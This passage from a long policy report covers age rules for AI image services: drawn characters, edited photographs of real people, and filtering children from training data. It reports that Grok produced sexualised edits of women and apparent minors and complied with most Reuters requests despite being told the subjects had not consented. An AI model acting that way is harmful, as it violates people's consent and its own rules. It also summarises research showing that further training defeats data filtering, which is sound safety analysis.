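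The best model misclassified about one face in four when sorting faces into children and adults. If teenagers count as children, answering "adult" every time would have been right for about 58% of the faces to which raters gave an age group. Training on book faces made no clear difference, but the researchers had only 700 faces to train on. The raters agreed only moderately, scoring 0.66 for two age groups and 0.52 for five on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

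The closest thing to a direct test on anime used facial measurements instead of an AI estimator. Bisiecka and Borysławski (2022), in *The assessment of the biological age of children's characters*, studied 173 characters aged 10 to 18 according to their source material. They divided distances such as pupil to chin by the distance between the pupils, then fitted equations to predict age from these ratios. The predictions were within two years of the stated age for 67% of male characters but only 35% of female ones.

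These results are weaker than they look. If the characters' ages were spread evenly, guessing 14 for everyone would be within two years of the right age for 56% of them, which is more than the method managed for female characters. The researchers also appear to have tested their equations on the same characters they used to fit them, which usually makes a method look more accurate than it is. And they included no characters over 18, so the study can't show how often the method would mistake an adult for a minor.

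The benchmark by Kireev and colleagues includes drawings and cartoons as well as photographs. The best method combined captions with face estimates and detected 75.3% of the images that showed children. The researchers say fictional depictions are one reason faces were missed, but don't report a separate error rate for drawings.

None of these tests measures how often software confuses a drawn 17-year-old with a drawn adult. A company that copies a threshold of 25 from photographs to drawings therefore cannot know how many minors it will miss. It also cannot assume that the request will show which images need a different check. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025) reports that some models trained on data with children filtered out produced more stylised people than models trained on unfiltered data.

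### Three sources of a character's age

An established character may have an age in the original work, such as a novel, a series or an official profile. Reviewers can look it up and will usually agree on it. Bisiecka and Borysławski suggest that forensic examiners could identify the character behind a piece of fan art and use the age its author gave. But a character can have several ages in one work, so when a story jumped forward in time, the two researchers chose pictures from early episodes. A viewer who doesn't know the work won't know the character's age.

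The *current image* is what later viewers see, and it may show the character as older, younger or in another style. The third source is the *user's statement*. As with realistic figures, it is much better evidence that a character is a minor than that the character is an adult.

A company needs to decide which source governs when sources disagree about a character's age. Under a strict policy, it refuses sexual content if any source points to a minor or if the image leaves the character's age in doubt. Under a narrow policy, it refuses if the user says the character is a minor or the character looks like one, but it relies on the age given in the original work when the image is unclear. Neither policy affects non-sexual images.

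| Character | Strict policy | Narrow policy |
|---|---|---|
| Child character presented as grown up | The original work governs: refuse | The current image governs: allow only a clearly adult figure |
| Ageless being with a childlike body | The current image governs: refuse | The current image governs: refuse |
| Adult drawn in a rounded style | The current image governs: refuse without clear adult traits | The original work can settle an uncertain image |
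| New character with no stated age | The missing statement governs: refuse | The current image governs: refuse if reviewers can't tell |

### Four characters

Suppose a cartoon series follows a 12-year-old detective, and a user wants to show her as a 35-year-old judge. The strict policy treats her as 12 because viewers, including children who watch the series, know her as a child. Its defenders can add that her new age is only the user's claim. On the narrow view, characters can grow up as people do, and a picture of a plainly middle-aged judge doesn't show a child.

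JanitorAI's policy falls between the two. It allows grown-up versions of fictional characters, but stating an adult age isn't enough. The creator must also give the character an adult's life and a convincingly mature appearance, and may not use artwork that shows the younger version. If the portrayal isn't credible, JanitorAI treats the character as being the original age. This is a sensible default for a service that can examine a full character profile. The strict policy better suits a service that receives only one short image request, because it has much less evidence of an adult life.

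Both policies should treat a 400-year-old forest spirit with the face and body of an eight-year-old as a minor. Age in years indicates adulthood only because humans mature on a known schedule. If spirits mature more slowly, or never, we can't tell from this one's age whether it is an adult. Viewers see a child, and a court applying the UK's impression test would reach the same conclusion. The policies could differ over a being with no human shape, such as a small round robot. Observers can't sensibly give it a human age, so a narrow policy would leave it outside the age rule unless the text presented it as a child.

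The third character is a 45-year-old accountant in a comic strip whose artist gives everyone round cheeks and huge eyes. A strict policy based on the image alone may exclude him. Under a narrow policy, reviewers can judge him by the strip's style. If the artist draws adults three heads tall and children two heads tall, an accountant three heads tall is an adult by the strip's conventions, although he would have a child's proportions in a photograph. Reviewers could compare him with non-sexual pictures of adults and children from the same strip.

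That comparison has a limit, because many people who see the picture won't know the strip. A style in which adults and children look identical also provides no evidence that a figure is an adult. The original work can resolve doubt about a figure's apparent age, but if most viewers unfamiliar with the style would see a young child, the service should refuse even under the narrow policy.

The last character is a wizard's apprentice whom a user has just invented, so there is no original work to consult, and the request gives no age. The strict policy treats a character with no stated age as underage, as JanitorAI does. Under the narrow policy, the service would judge the finished picture and refuse it if reviewers couldn't tell whether the character was an adult. The service could also instruct its model to give characters of unstated age clear adult features whenever the request is sexual,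 then check whether the model has done so.

### Is anyone harmed by a drawing?

The main argument against treating drawings like photographs, as Bisiecka and Borysławski summarise it, is that the characters are fictitious and no real person takes part in making them. This is plainly correct for an invented character drawn by hand. It is less clearly correct for AI-generated drawings, because a model's training data may include records of real abuse, though that is a better argument for cleaning the data than for banning drawings.

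Opponents of broad rules also argue that they suppress adult art. Japan's exclusion of manga from its child-protection law reflects the medium's legal recognition as art, according to *Unveiling AI's Threats to Child Protection* (2025). Because soft features are popular in anime, a standard designed for photographs could affect many ordinary adult characters. This effect is plausible, but nobody appears to have measured how much lawful work such rules remove.

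In *Fantasy Sexual Material Use by People with Attractions to Children*, Lievesley, Harper and colleagues (2023) found little data on whether fictional sexual material leads people attracted to children to offend. Evidence from related areas showed no meaningful association between such material and sexual aggression. This counts against a large general effect but doesn't rule out an effect on some people attracted to children. The reviewers called for more research on whether the material raises or lowers their risk of offending.

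Supporters of broad rules argue that drawings normalise abuse and that offenders use them to groom children. *The Characteristics of Virtual Child Sexual Abuse Material Offenders*, an analysis of newspaper reports, cites a prosecutor who made both claims and the director of a survivors' centre who called the link with later abuse "very real". One offender feared that the material would lead him to do worse. These people have relevant experience, but newspapers mostly cover people who were caught, and their reports can't show how many viewers never harm a child.

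The claim that drawings normalise abuse requires evidence that they change what viewers do. The grooming claim requires only evidence that some offenders show drawings to children to make abuse seem acceptable, which is plausible even if drawings have no general effect on viewers. How often this happens is unknown.

Newer research doesn't settle either claim. In *Crossing the Line*, de Roos and Willkomm (2026) surveyed 228 men and found that escalation in pornography use was concentrated in more extreme and niche categories. But they questioned the men only once and didn't focus on drawings, so the survey can't show that drawings lead to anything. *Artificial intelligence and child sexual abuse* (2025) reviewed 33 studies published up to March 2024, none of which examined how offenders use AI.

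The third argument for broad rules is that a stylised picture may show a real child. *Virtual child sexual abuse material depicts fictitious children* (Christensen, Pearson and Moritz, University of the Sunshine Coast, 2022) warns that offenders can use virtual material to disguise real abuse. Some documented images were only partly fictional. The newspaper analysis includes a man who made animated images from photographs of girls in his area, and Japan's Supreme Court ruled on a man's computer graphics based on old photographs. These cases do not show that the problem is common.

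This is the strongest of the three arguments for a generative service, because a reviewer can't tell from a drawing whether it began as a photograph. The service can check whether the user uploaded a picture or named a real person. If the user did either, the service should apply its rule for real people, however cartoonish the result. The argument is weaker when the user has only described an invented character in words.

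The evidence therefore supports refusing sexual drawings of figures who clearly look like children. Their possible uses in grooming and disguise are serious, several countries ban them, and adults who want pictures of adults lose very little. There is much less support for refusing every large-eyed character, which may restrict adult art considerably for a speculative benefit to children.

### Choosing among the services' rules

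RM11 has the broadest rule. It prohibits "stylized youth features" and may remove anything age-ambiguous. Read literally, the rule covers many adult cartoon characters. It also depends on reviewers agreeing about which drawings are ambiguous, but the raters of children's books often disagreed even about broad age groups.

A requirement for clear adult traits is easier to satisfy, because an artist can keep the large eyes and show adulthood through the rest of the figure and the character's circumstances. RM11 also has this requirement, and JanitorAI applies it to grown-up versions of child characters. The company should judge adult traits against other adults in the same style. Otherwise the artist has to draw realistically to prove the character's age.

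A character's age in the source work is the most predictable test, and JanitorAI starts with it for established characters. Used alone, it would allow a childlike figure whose official profile gives an adult age, and it cannot be applied to new characters. A service should therefore count a source age under 18 against a picture, but an adult source age should never excuse a figure who looks like a child.

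A service that allows adult sexual content could combine the last two rules. It would start from the character's age in the source material, if one is given, accept a grown-up version only if the whole portrayal is adult, and require clear adult traits in every other character. If reviewers who know the style can't tell whether a character is an adult, the service should refuse the picture but not report the user, as with realistic figures of doubtful age.

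## Handle edited pictures of real people

When a user uploads a photograph of a real person, actual age matters again, because that person has a birth date even if the service doesn't know it. But the edited picture also has an apparent age, which can differ from the person's actual age, especially if the photograph is old or the user asks for changes that make the person look older or younger.

### Which age should govern

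A 16-year-old who looks 25 is a minor, and a sexual edit of her photograph harms her no matter how old viewers think she is. Her appearance is only evidence of her age, and in this case it is misleading evidence.

A 24-year-old who looks 16 is an adult, so the photograph shows no child. The service still has to consider how old she looks in the edited picture, because Canadian and Australian law can cover it, and in the UK an AI edit may turn her photograph into a pseudo-photograph, subject to the impression test.

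If a woman was 11 when a photograph of her was taken, a sexual edit of it shows an 11-year-old, even if she is now 30.

Users can also change how old someone looks. If a sexual edit makes a 30-year-old look 12, viewers and investigators will see a child, even though the original photograph shows an adult. If the edit makes a 12-year-old look 25, strangers may be fooled, but the user has still made a sexual picture from a child's photograph, and people who know her may recognise her.

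| Person | Age in the photograph | Apparent age in the result | Fact that should govern a sexual edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor who looks adult | 16 | 25 | Age in the photograph |
| Adult who looks like a minor | 24 | 16 | Apparent age in the result |
| Adult in a childhood photograph | 11 | 11 | Age in the photograph |
| Adult made to look younger | 30 | 12 | Apparent age in the result |
| Child made to look older | 12 | 25 | Age in the photograph |

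A service that operates worldwide should refuse all five. It can do so with one rule, refusing any sexual edit if the person was under 18 in the photograph or appears to be under 18 in the result.

This test uses the person's age in the photograph, not their age today. Nobody is younger today than in an old photograph, so checking today's age can't catch any additional minors. It can wrongly clear a picture of one, because a 30-year-old's passport shows that she is an adult even if the photograph shows her as a child. A service that accepts ID therefore also has to establish the photograph's date, most simply by having the person take a new photograph in the app.

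### The "identifiable minor" in US law

Section 2256 of the U.S. Code has a separate clause for edited pictures. It covers a picture that someone has "created, adapted, or modified" so that an "identifiable minor" appears to engage in sexually explicit conduct. The Supreme Court did not rule on this clause in its 2002 decision.

An identifiable minor must be recognisable as an actual person by their face, likeness or another feature, such as a unique birthmark. They must also have been under 18 when someone made or altered the picture, or their "image as a minor" must have been used to make it. Prosecutors don't have to prove who the person is.

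The definition of an identifiable minor covers people whose image as a minor was used, so it protects adults in childhood photographs. If a user alters a picture of a 30-year-old taken when she was 11, she is an identifiable minor even though she is now an adult. The definition doesn't mention apparent age, so it also includes a 16-year-old who looks 25, and a 12-year-old made to look 25 as long as people can still recognise her.

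The 30-year-old made to look 12 falls outside the definition, because she was an adult when the user made the edit and the user had no childhood picture of her. Prosecutors would have to rely on the "indistinguishable" clause, which defines explicit conduct more narrowly and may have little force when no real child is involved. A company that copied the identifiable-minor clause into its policy would therefore still need a test of apparent age.

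Congress limited both clauses to sexual acts and the "lascivious exhibition" of certain parts of the body. An edit that puts a child in ordinary swimwear would usually fall outside them. That limit matters for interpreting the largest known case of AI edits of real people.

### The Grok episode

On 29 December 2025 Elon Musk announced that users of X, his social media platform, could edit any image there with one click, according to Red Hot Cyber's *The Grok scandal* (2026). Grok, the chatbot made by his company xAI, did the editing. Two days later Musk posted a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini.

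In the New York Times investigation *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok's public account in nine days, up from 311,762 in the previous nine. Many users had asked Grok to undress women and children in real photographs or to pose them sexually. Bloomberg Law's *Grok Sexual Images Draw Rebuke, France Flags Content as Illegal* (2026) reported that by 2 January Grok had posted pictures of minors wearing very little, although its usage rules forbid sexualising children.

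### Where the figure of 23,000 comes from

The best-known estimate is that Grok made about three million sexualised images in eleven days, and that some 23,000 of them appeared to show children. It comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), which researches online hate and disinformation. Musk had sued CCDH in 2023 over an earlier study of X. CCDH took a random sample of 20,000 of the images that Grok produced from 29 December to 8 January. It classed 12,995 of them as sexualised, and 101 of those as likely to show children. Scaling these counts up to the total of about 4.6 million images gave 3,002,712 and 23,338. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the results.

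The larger figure is statistically reliable under CCDH's definition. The smaller one is based on 101 images, so sampling error alone gives it a 95% range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

CCDH used OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini to judge how old the people in each image looked. Red Hot Cyber reports that researchers then checked every image of a child by hand to confirm that the subject was clearly a minor. Digital Watch's *Analysis reveals Grok generated 3 million sexualised images* describes the people in these images as "appearing under 18". So the estimate counts apparent minors without using the real people's birth dates.

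The manual check could correct the model when it mistook adults for children, but not when it mistook children for adults. If the model missed 10% of the children, the sample contained about 112 such images instead of 101. Counting only people who are *clearly* minors also excludes many older teenagers. The method therefore probably undercounts photorealistic images of children. CCDH separately estimated that there were about 9,900 cartoon-style images of children.

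Two other analyses of the same episode used different definitions.

| Analysis | Images examined | Sexualised content | Children |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCDH | 20,000, from 29 December to 8 January | 65% sexualised | 101 sexualised images |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000, from 1 to 7 January | At least 41% were sexualised images of women | No estimate |
| AI Forensics | About 20,000, from 25 December to 1 January | 53% showed people in minimal attire | 30 images of girls or young women in minimal attire |

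The research group AI Forensics used Google's Gemini to judge age (*Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors*, 2026). Gemini put someone at 18 or younger in 2% of the images, or about 400, a threshold that includes 18-year-old adults. When the researchers examined those images by hand, they found 30 of young, "sometimes very young", women and girls in minimal attire, according to the group's *Flash Report*. That is 0.15% of the sample, less than a third of CCDH's share. The difference may be partly because most of AI Forensics' sample predates the surge.

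Some later accounts described the 23,000 images as CSAM. The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*, for example, attributes to CCDH a finding that Grok created "child sexual abuse material every 41 seconds". The interval is right for 23,338 images in eleven days, but the label is wrong because CCDH was counting sexualised images. It counted an image as sexualised if it showed someone in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. Some of those images of children may well be CSAM, particularly under UK law, but nobody has published a count.

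IWF's findings from the time are another reason not to call them all CSAM. On 8 January the hotline said it had found criminal images of girls aged 11 to 13 on a dark-web forum, whose users claimed to have made them with Grok (Internet Watch Foundation, *AI tool Grok used to create child sexual abuse imagery, watchdog says*, 2026). Bloomberg Law's *Illegal Images Allegedly Made by Musk’s Grok, Watchdog Says* (2026) adds that IWF had found nothing so clearly illegal from Grok on X itself. Musk said that month that he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok" (IBTimes UK, *Man Dies by Suicide After Using Grok AI*). His denial doesn't cover clothed but sexualised images, which make up an unknown share of CCDH's count.

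### What xAI changed

On 8 January X limited Grok's image generation on the platform to paying users. About a week later it said nobody could use Grok's public account to make images of real people in revealing clothing "such as bikinis". Conger and colleagues found that Grok then mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. X didn't extend the restrictions to Grok's own app and website.

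The changes had a large effect on X. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* reports that the share of images showing people in minimal attire had fallen from about half to below 10% by 13–14 January. Most of that fall probably came before the ban on revealing clothing, so the limit to paying users may have caused much of it. But a user's subscription doesn't show how old the person in the picture is or whether they consented. On 19 January, AI Forensics was still finding images made with Grok's separate image tool that showed people it suspected were minors.

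After the new restrictions, nine Reuters reporters tested Grok by uploading fully clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asking for sexualised or humiliating edits, often stating that the person hadn't consented. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*, which carries the Reuters report, reports that Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests in mid-January and 29 of 43 in late January. The drop from 82% to 67% is small enough to be chance. In 31 of the 45 mid-January cases where Grok complied, the reporters had warned that the person was particularly vulnerable. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused identical or nearly identical requests.

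Everyone in the photographs was an adult, so these tests don't measure how well Grok recognises minors. They do show a more basic failure. Grok was told that the people had not consented, which was enough reason to refuse, but it usually complied anyway.

On 23 January, 35 attorneys general from 31 states, three territories and the District of Columbia wrote to xAI. According to the Wisconsin Department of Justice's *AG Kaul, Bipartisan Coalition of AGs Demand Action from xAI* (2026), they asked the company to explain how it would make Grok incapable of producing nonconsensual intimate images and CSAM, remove those it had already made, act against the users responsible, and let X users control whether Grok can edit their content. The last demand would do the most to prevent these images without anyone having to judge age, because people of any age could stop Grok from editing their photographs.

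### Lawsuits over childhood photographs

Three Tennessee teenagers sued xAI earlier in 2026, and an amended complaint in July added two plaintiffs and a second defendant, Stability AI, which makes Stable Diffusion. Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026), an NPR report, describes the new allegations, which no court has yet tested. One new plaintiff, who is in her twenties, alleges that her stepfather used Grok to make about 7,000 sexually explicit images and videos from one photograph taken when she was about 11. xAI, which has since renamed itself SpaceXAI, didn't respond to NPR's request for comment. Stability AI called any suggestion that safety isn't a top priority "categorically wrong".

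IBTimes UK describes this plaintiff as an 11-year-old girl, but that was her age in the photograph, not her age now. According to Lieff Cabraser, one of the firms that brought her case, the proposed classes cover people "whose real images as minors were used" to make explicit content, however old those people are today.

An August lawsuit involves even older pictures. NDTV's *Elon Musk's xAI Sued For Using Child Survivor Photos* reports that the plaintiff, a survivor whom NCMEC first identified in the early 2000s, alleges that Grok used images of her abuse to make new ones. Both suits rely on Masha's Law, which lets victims of federal CSAM offences recover at least $150,000 per violation. According to the notes in the U.S. Code, Congress changed the law's wording in 2006 from a person who "is" a minor to a person who "was" one. Without that change, a survivor might have lost her claim when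 she turned eighteen.

### Laws on edited intimate images

Other laws protect adults as well as children and depend mainly on consent. Since May 2026, the US Take It Down Act has required platforms to remove nonconsensual intimate images on request. This helps only after someone has made and posted the image. The law also appears not to cover many of Grok's edits. Reuters notes that it could cover images of nudity and explicit sex acts, but its reporters neither requested nor received those. The Senate has also unanimously passed the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims sue over sexually explicit AI images, according to *Breaking Down a Class Action Lawsuit Filed Over Grok 'Undressing' Controversy* (Hendrix, 2026). The act had not become law as of late January 2026.

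A lawyer told Reuters that people in Britain who create nonconsensual sexualised images can face prosecution, and that a company that fails to police its tools can face large fines under the Online Safety Act 2023. The EU goes further towards prevention. Its Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since July 2026, bans AI-generated intimate imagery and CSAM from 2 December 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

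### Refuse unless the person has consented

Even a perfect age filter would have stopped only 101 of the 12,995 sexualised images in CCDH's sample from the Grok episode, less than 1%. It would not have protected the woman in the case Hendrix describes, an adult who posted a clothed photo of herself on X and found the next day that Grok had publicly posted an edited version showing her in a bikini.

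A real age filter would also have operated in the age range where estimators are weakest. AI Forensics put the median apparent age of the women in Grok's images at 22.5. A safety margin with a threshold of 25 would have covered more than half of them but left older women unprotected.

A better rule is to refuse every sexualised edit of a real person unless that person has proved their consent. A 17-year-old and a 19-year-old then get the same protection, and the service doesn't have to tell them apart. Age becomes a question only for the few requests that come with proof of consent, and those are the requests for which the service can also ask for a birth date. A company could write:

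> We refuse any edit that sexualises a real person unless that person has proved that they consent to it, are an adult now and were an adult when the photograph was taken. We treat everyone shown in an uploaded photograph or named in a request as real. Nobody can consent on behalf of a child. We also refuse if the person appears to be under 18 in the result.

Because of the sentence about uploaded photographs, the service doesn't have to decide whether a face is real. It will sometimes protect a generated person who needs no protection, but this inconveniences the user very little.

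Even with the rule, a reviewer has to judge whether a refused request concerned a child, because US law requires companies to report suspected CSAM to NCMEC. The rule also works only if the company can see the request, and Stability AI can't see requests when people run its models on their own machines.

### Swimwear, medical pictures and consenting adults

The service should decide whether an edit is sexualised by comparing the result with the original. It should refuse if the edit exposes more of the body, makes the clothing more revealing or adds a sexual pose. A parent could still brighten the sky in a beach photograph, because the child is unchanged. A list of garments would block that edit, and the leotards showed that such a list is a poor definition. If the original is already sexual, the service should refuse any edit if the person is or may be a minor, and require the person's consent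 if they are an adult.

Some harmless requests would still fail. A shopper may want to see herself in a swimsuit before buying it, and a shop can get her consent by having her take the picture in its app. A father may want to put his daughter in swimwear for a holiday card, but the service can't distinguish him from a stranger who has her school photograph, and he loses little if it refuses.

Medical pictures may show nudity without sexualising anyone. A surgeon may want to show a patient the likely result of a breast reconstruction, and a dermatologist may need to crop a picture of a child's rash. Both edits should be allowed under a rule against sexualising people, but a rule against nudity would block them. However, the comparison test would flag the surgeon's edit if it started from a clothed photograph. A general-purpose service has no good way to confirm that the user is a surgeon,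 but clinical software can rely on the hospital's checks and consent records.

The rule burdens consenting adults most. A performer who edits her own photographs has to hand over ID and a new picture, and an adult who looks 16 may still be refused after passing every check. Storing the ID and new picture with sexual images creates a serious risk if they leak, so the service should keep only a record that the check succeeded. Proof of identity also can't show that a partner agreed freely, so the partner should be able to limit consent to particular pictures and withdraw it later.

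Requiring consent would also block some satire. Musk could presumably consent to his own bikini picture, but a cartoonist who wants to show a president in his underwear won't get permission. A company could exempt obvious caricatures of adult politicians that contain no nudity or sexual acts. It would then have to decide who counts as a politician and which caricatures are obvious, but it could usually look up a politician's date of birth instead of guessing their age.

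## Decide whether to remove children from training data

Before anyone makes a request, a developer can remove pictures of children from a model's training data. A model that has never seen a child should be unable to draw one, so nobody would have to judge the age of each figure it produces. Someone does, however, have to judge the age of everyone in the training pictures. The fullest test of this approach is *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* by Ana-Maria Creţu, Klim Kireev and colleagues, a December 2025 study accepted at the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. It found that filtering gives limited protection when a company keeps its model on its own servers, and none when it releases the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

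### Why removing CSAM isn't enough

Every developer should remove CSAM from its training data, because the material records the abuse of real children and a model can learn to reproduce it. The usual tools are hashes (digital fingerprints of files that hotlines have already identified), classifiers that look for new material, and lists of websites to avoid. *Position* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that these tools miss some CSAM because detection is imperfect, the datasets are enormous, and people who check the material by eye risk trauma. Nobody knows whether removing 99.9% of it would stop a model from learning to produce more. Kale and colleagues also want developers to ask survivors what they think of incomplete removal, since the remaining pictures show real victims.

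Even complete removal would leave a second problem, because image models can combine concepts they learned separately. A model can draw an astronaut on a horse without having seen one, and it might likewise combine ordinary pictures of children with adult sexual content. Kale and colleagues tested this ability with harmless concepts. They trained models on pictures of blond people and pictures of people in glasses, with no picture showing both. The models could draw blond people in glasses, but only above a certain amount of training data, so removing enough pictures might prevent the combination.

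### What a developer can leave out

A developer can make it harder for a model to produce sexual images of children by removing either children or adult sexual content from its training data. Without children, the model can still draw adults but is worse at depicting families and classrooms. Removing adult sexual content sacrifices little if the company bans such content anyway. Runway, which makes AI video tools, takes this second approach. In *Our Approach to Child Safety*, McDowell (2026) writes that the company uses hashes, classifiers and language models to avoid training on sexual content involving "minors or adults". These filters miss some content. Developers trained Stable Diffusion 2 without pictures that scored high for sexual content, but Creţu and colleagues note that researchers in later studies still generated explicit images with it.

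A company that offers both family pictures and adult sexual content could train two models, one on data without sexual content and one on data without children. The adult model would need more care, because any pictures of children left in its data would be mixed with sexual content. The safest source would be licensed pictures of performers whose dates of birth the producer has on record. The company could then rely on the performers' actual ages, although the model might still draw adults who look like minors. The company would also have to train the adult model from scratch, because adapting the family model would combine children and sexual content in one model.

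*Pristine Models* (2026) describes a training method that encourages a single model to store some of what it learns from unsafe pictures in a part that the developer can remove, while keeping the general benefits of training on all the data. The paper's examples of unsafe concepts are celebrities, copyrighted characters and weapons. Deciding what the removable part should contain is harder when the problem is a combination of two concepts that are lawful separately.

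The developer could also train on everything except CSAM and rely on filtering outputs. This preserves every legitimate use, but the model can still produce the harmful combination whenever the filter fails. At the other extreme, the developer could remove all pictures of people. Creţu and colleagues describe an earlier model trained this way, and its developers could not get it to draw people. That is the clearest success for data filtering, but few companies could sell a model with this limitation.

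### What Thorn asks for and what companies report

In its 2024 guidance, Thorn asks developers to remove CSAM from training data, avoid sources known to contain it, and report any they find. It also asks them to make "best efforts" to keep depictions of children separate from adult sexual content, but only for open-source models. For closed models, it recommends checking inputs and outputs. Thorn is stricter about models built to make people look younger, and says their training data should contain no adult sexual content.

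Meta (2024) and the other companies that signed Thorn's principles acknowledged that models can combine the concepts of children and adult sexual content. The principles commit them to "addressing the risk" but don't specify how. Stability AI's *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse* goes further and lists separating the two among the company's own commitments.

*Safety by Design* (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025) collects the signatories' accounts of their progress, which Thorn did not audit. Of the companies whose answers it sets out, only Metaphysic, which makes AI video for film studios, described separating sexual content from pictures of children. Metaphysic said its sexual-content detector was about 95% accurate and its age-estimation tools generally did worse. Google and Meta described removing CSAM, and OpenAI said it removed CSAM "and other harmful content". Mistral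 AI reported removing all nudity, and Anthropic had begun to filter sexual content from web images, but neither had an image generator of its own. Amazon, Microsoft and Stability AI referred Thorn to their existing reports. Some of these companies may do more than they disclose.

Thorn's 2025 summary, *Safety by Design*, concludes that removing CSAM "isn't enough" and that more companies need a plan for combined concepts. It also warns that general filters for adult content can miss CSAM, so a developer that removes all nudity still has to search for CSAM separately.

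### Which pictures show a child?

Creţu and colleagues define a child as "any depiction of a human under 18 years of age". The definition covers drawings, sculptures and pictures that show only part of a body. They include art because a model could learn a child's shape from a sculpture and then render it realistically.

The researchers applied the definition by apparent age, following the labelling rules of Kireev and colleagues, although its wording seems to refer to actual age. Their filter therefore keeps a 17-year-old who looks 22 in the data and removes a 22-year-old who looks 16.

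The team compared more than 20 automated detectors on samples from two public sets of captioned pictures, CC3M and LAION-Face. Some detectors estimated ages from faces or bodies, some used a vision-language model to judge whether the picture showed a child, and others analyzed the caption. For each kind of evidence, the table shows the detector that found the most children. A "wrong flag" is a picture without a child that the detector marked as showing one.

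| Evidence | CC3M: children found | CC3M: wrong flags | LAION-Face: children found | LAION-Face: wrong flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caption only | 58.8% | 5.9% | 67.5% | 7.0% |
| Picture only | 87.9% | 10.9% | 86.1% | 7.1% |
| Both | 93.9% | 35.0% | 92.4% | 13.3% |

The best result, about 94%, is well above the 75.3% that Kireev and colleagues had reached on the same CC3M sample. But the detector that achieved it also wrongly flagged more than a third of the pictures without a child, partly because it searched captions for any of 556 terms, even inside longer words. For example, it flagged a caption containing "celebration" because the word includes "brat".

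The best detectors are also slow. The researchers estimate that labelling about two billion pictures one at a time would take between 10 and 476 years, depending on the detector. Running many computers in parallel can shorten this but costs more. For LAION-Face, the team settled for a cheaper detector that found 87.3% of the children.

### Six million pictures left over

In a dataset with 100 million pictures of children, a detector that finds 94% of them misses 6 million, and one that finds 87.3% misses 12.7 million. A detector would have to find 99.99% to miss only 10,000.

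Even 10,000 pictures of children might be too many. After filtering, CC3M still had an estimated 9,800, and a model trained on it could still generate images of children. But CC3M is a small dataset, so those pictures made up a much larger share than 10,000 would in a dataset of billions. If the share matters more than the number, a large developer would have an easier task than the CC3M result suggests.

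The filter also removed 27% of the pictures in CC3M, although only about 7% show children. It removed about three pictures without children for every picture of a child. In a larger dataset with the same mix, removing 94 million pictures of children would mean losing roughly 290 million others.

### The test with glasses

The researchers could not legally or ethically test whether filtering prevents CSAM, so they tested a harmless substitute, images of a child wearing glasses. They chose glasses because, like sexual content, glasses can change how recognisable a person is and whether they look like a child. They trained pairs of models from scratch, one on the full data and one on the filtered data, and kept everything else as similar as possible. People recruited online then judged whether the models' pictures showed a child wearing glasses.

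The main measure was how many requests a person would need for a 95% chance of at least one success. If each request succeeds independently with probability *r*, the chance of at least one success in *n* requests is

1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ

and the measure is the smallest *n* for which this reaches 0.95. The filtered CC3M model needed 12 requests and the filtered LAION-Face model 9, which correspond to success rates of roughly 23% and 30% per request. More determined attempts brought the numbers down to 9 and 7. Creţu and colleagues suggest that a developer could aim for a defence that takes an offender something like 20 years to defeat. Twelve requests take a few minutes.

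Filtering made raters much less confident that the models' pictures showed a child wearing glasses, and the children they did see looked older. The table gives the children's average apparent age in years. The last column is for filtered models after further training, which anyone with the weights can do.

| Training data | Unfiltered | Filtered | Filtered, after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
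| CC3M | 7.6 | 15.0 | 11.3 |
| LAION-Face | 7.4 | 15.4 | 9.9 |

Further training also removed nearly all the added difficulty. The CC3M model then needed only one more request than its unfiltered counterpart, and the LAION-Face model needed no more than its own.

The team also adapted models to the likeness of particular children, and filtering made no significant difference to whether those models could draw the child. The test was small, with three children and five raters from the team. If the result holds more widely, removing children from training data would not help prevent sexual deepfakes of real children, the harm with the strongest evidence.

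A better detector would not solve the problem for released models, because users can train them further. To simulate a perfect filter, the researchers chose a cartoon character that first appeared after the release of the Stable Diffusion version they tested. They could not get the model to draw the character with prompts alone, but after further training, 87 of 100 pictures showed the character wearing glasses.

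Creţu and colleagues acknowledge that their models were small and that CSAM is more complex than a child in glasses. If a complex combination takes more examples to learn, filtering might protect better than the test suggests. But the researchers expect larger datasets to weaken the protection, because filtering would leave more pictures of children behind. The experiment can't show which effect is larger in a commercial model. The finding about released weights is more reliable, because it held even when no pictures of children were left in the training data.

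### Side effects on women, mothers and playgrounds

Removing pictures of children also changes what a model learns about the other things in those pictures. Creţu and colleagues prompted their models for pictures of women, mothers and playgrounds. Both models trained on filtered data drew mothers who looked older. The filtered LAION-Face model also had more trouble drawing playgrounds, and more often drew women and mothers in a painted or otherwise stylised form. The researchers also noticed more mothers with head coverings, but did not measure this.

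A more selective filter, which wrongly flagged fewer images, corrected the changes to mothers' ages and the stylised women on LAION-Face. On CC3M it introduced new problems, including fewer recognisable playgrounds. Filtering barely changed a standard measure of overall image quality, so a developer relying on that measure would miss most of these effects. Training on more data should make playgrounds easier to draw again, but it won't necessarily correct how mothers look, because the filter removes some kinds of pictures of mothers more than others.

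Many people have good reasons to want pictures of children. An illustrator may need a picture of a seven-year-old for a children's book, a clinic may need one for an asthma leaflet, and a father may want one for a birthday card. A model that draws teenagers when asked for young children is of little use to them. Filtering also removes young-looking adults wrongly flagged as children, including some with small builds or growth conditions, so the model may draw such adults less well. This extends the unfairness of appearance-based rules to requests that have nothing to do with sex.

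Thorn also wants companies to address combined concepts in text models. Removing children from written training data would harm these models even more, because they would lose much of what they need to answer a parent's question about a fever or a teenager's question about puberty.

### Compared with filtering outputs

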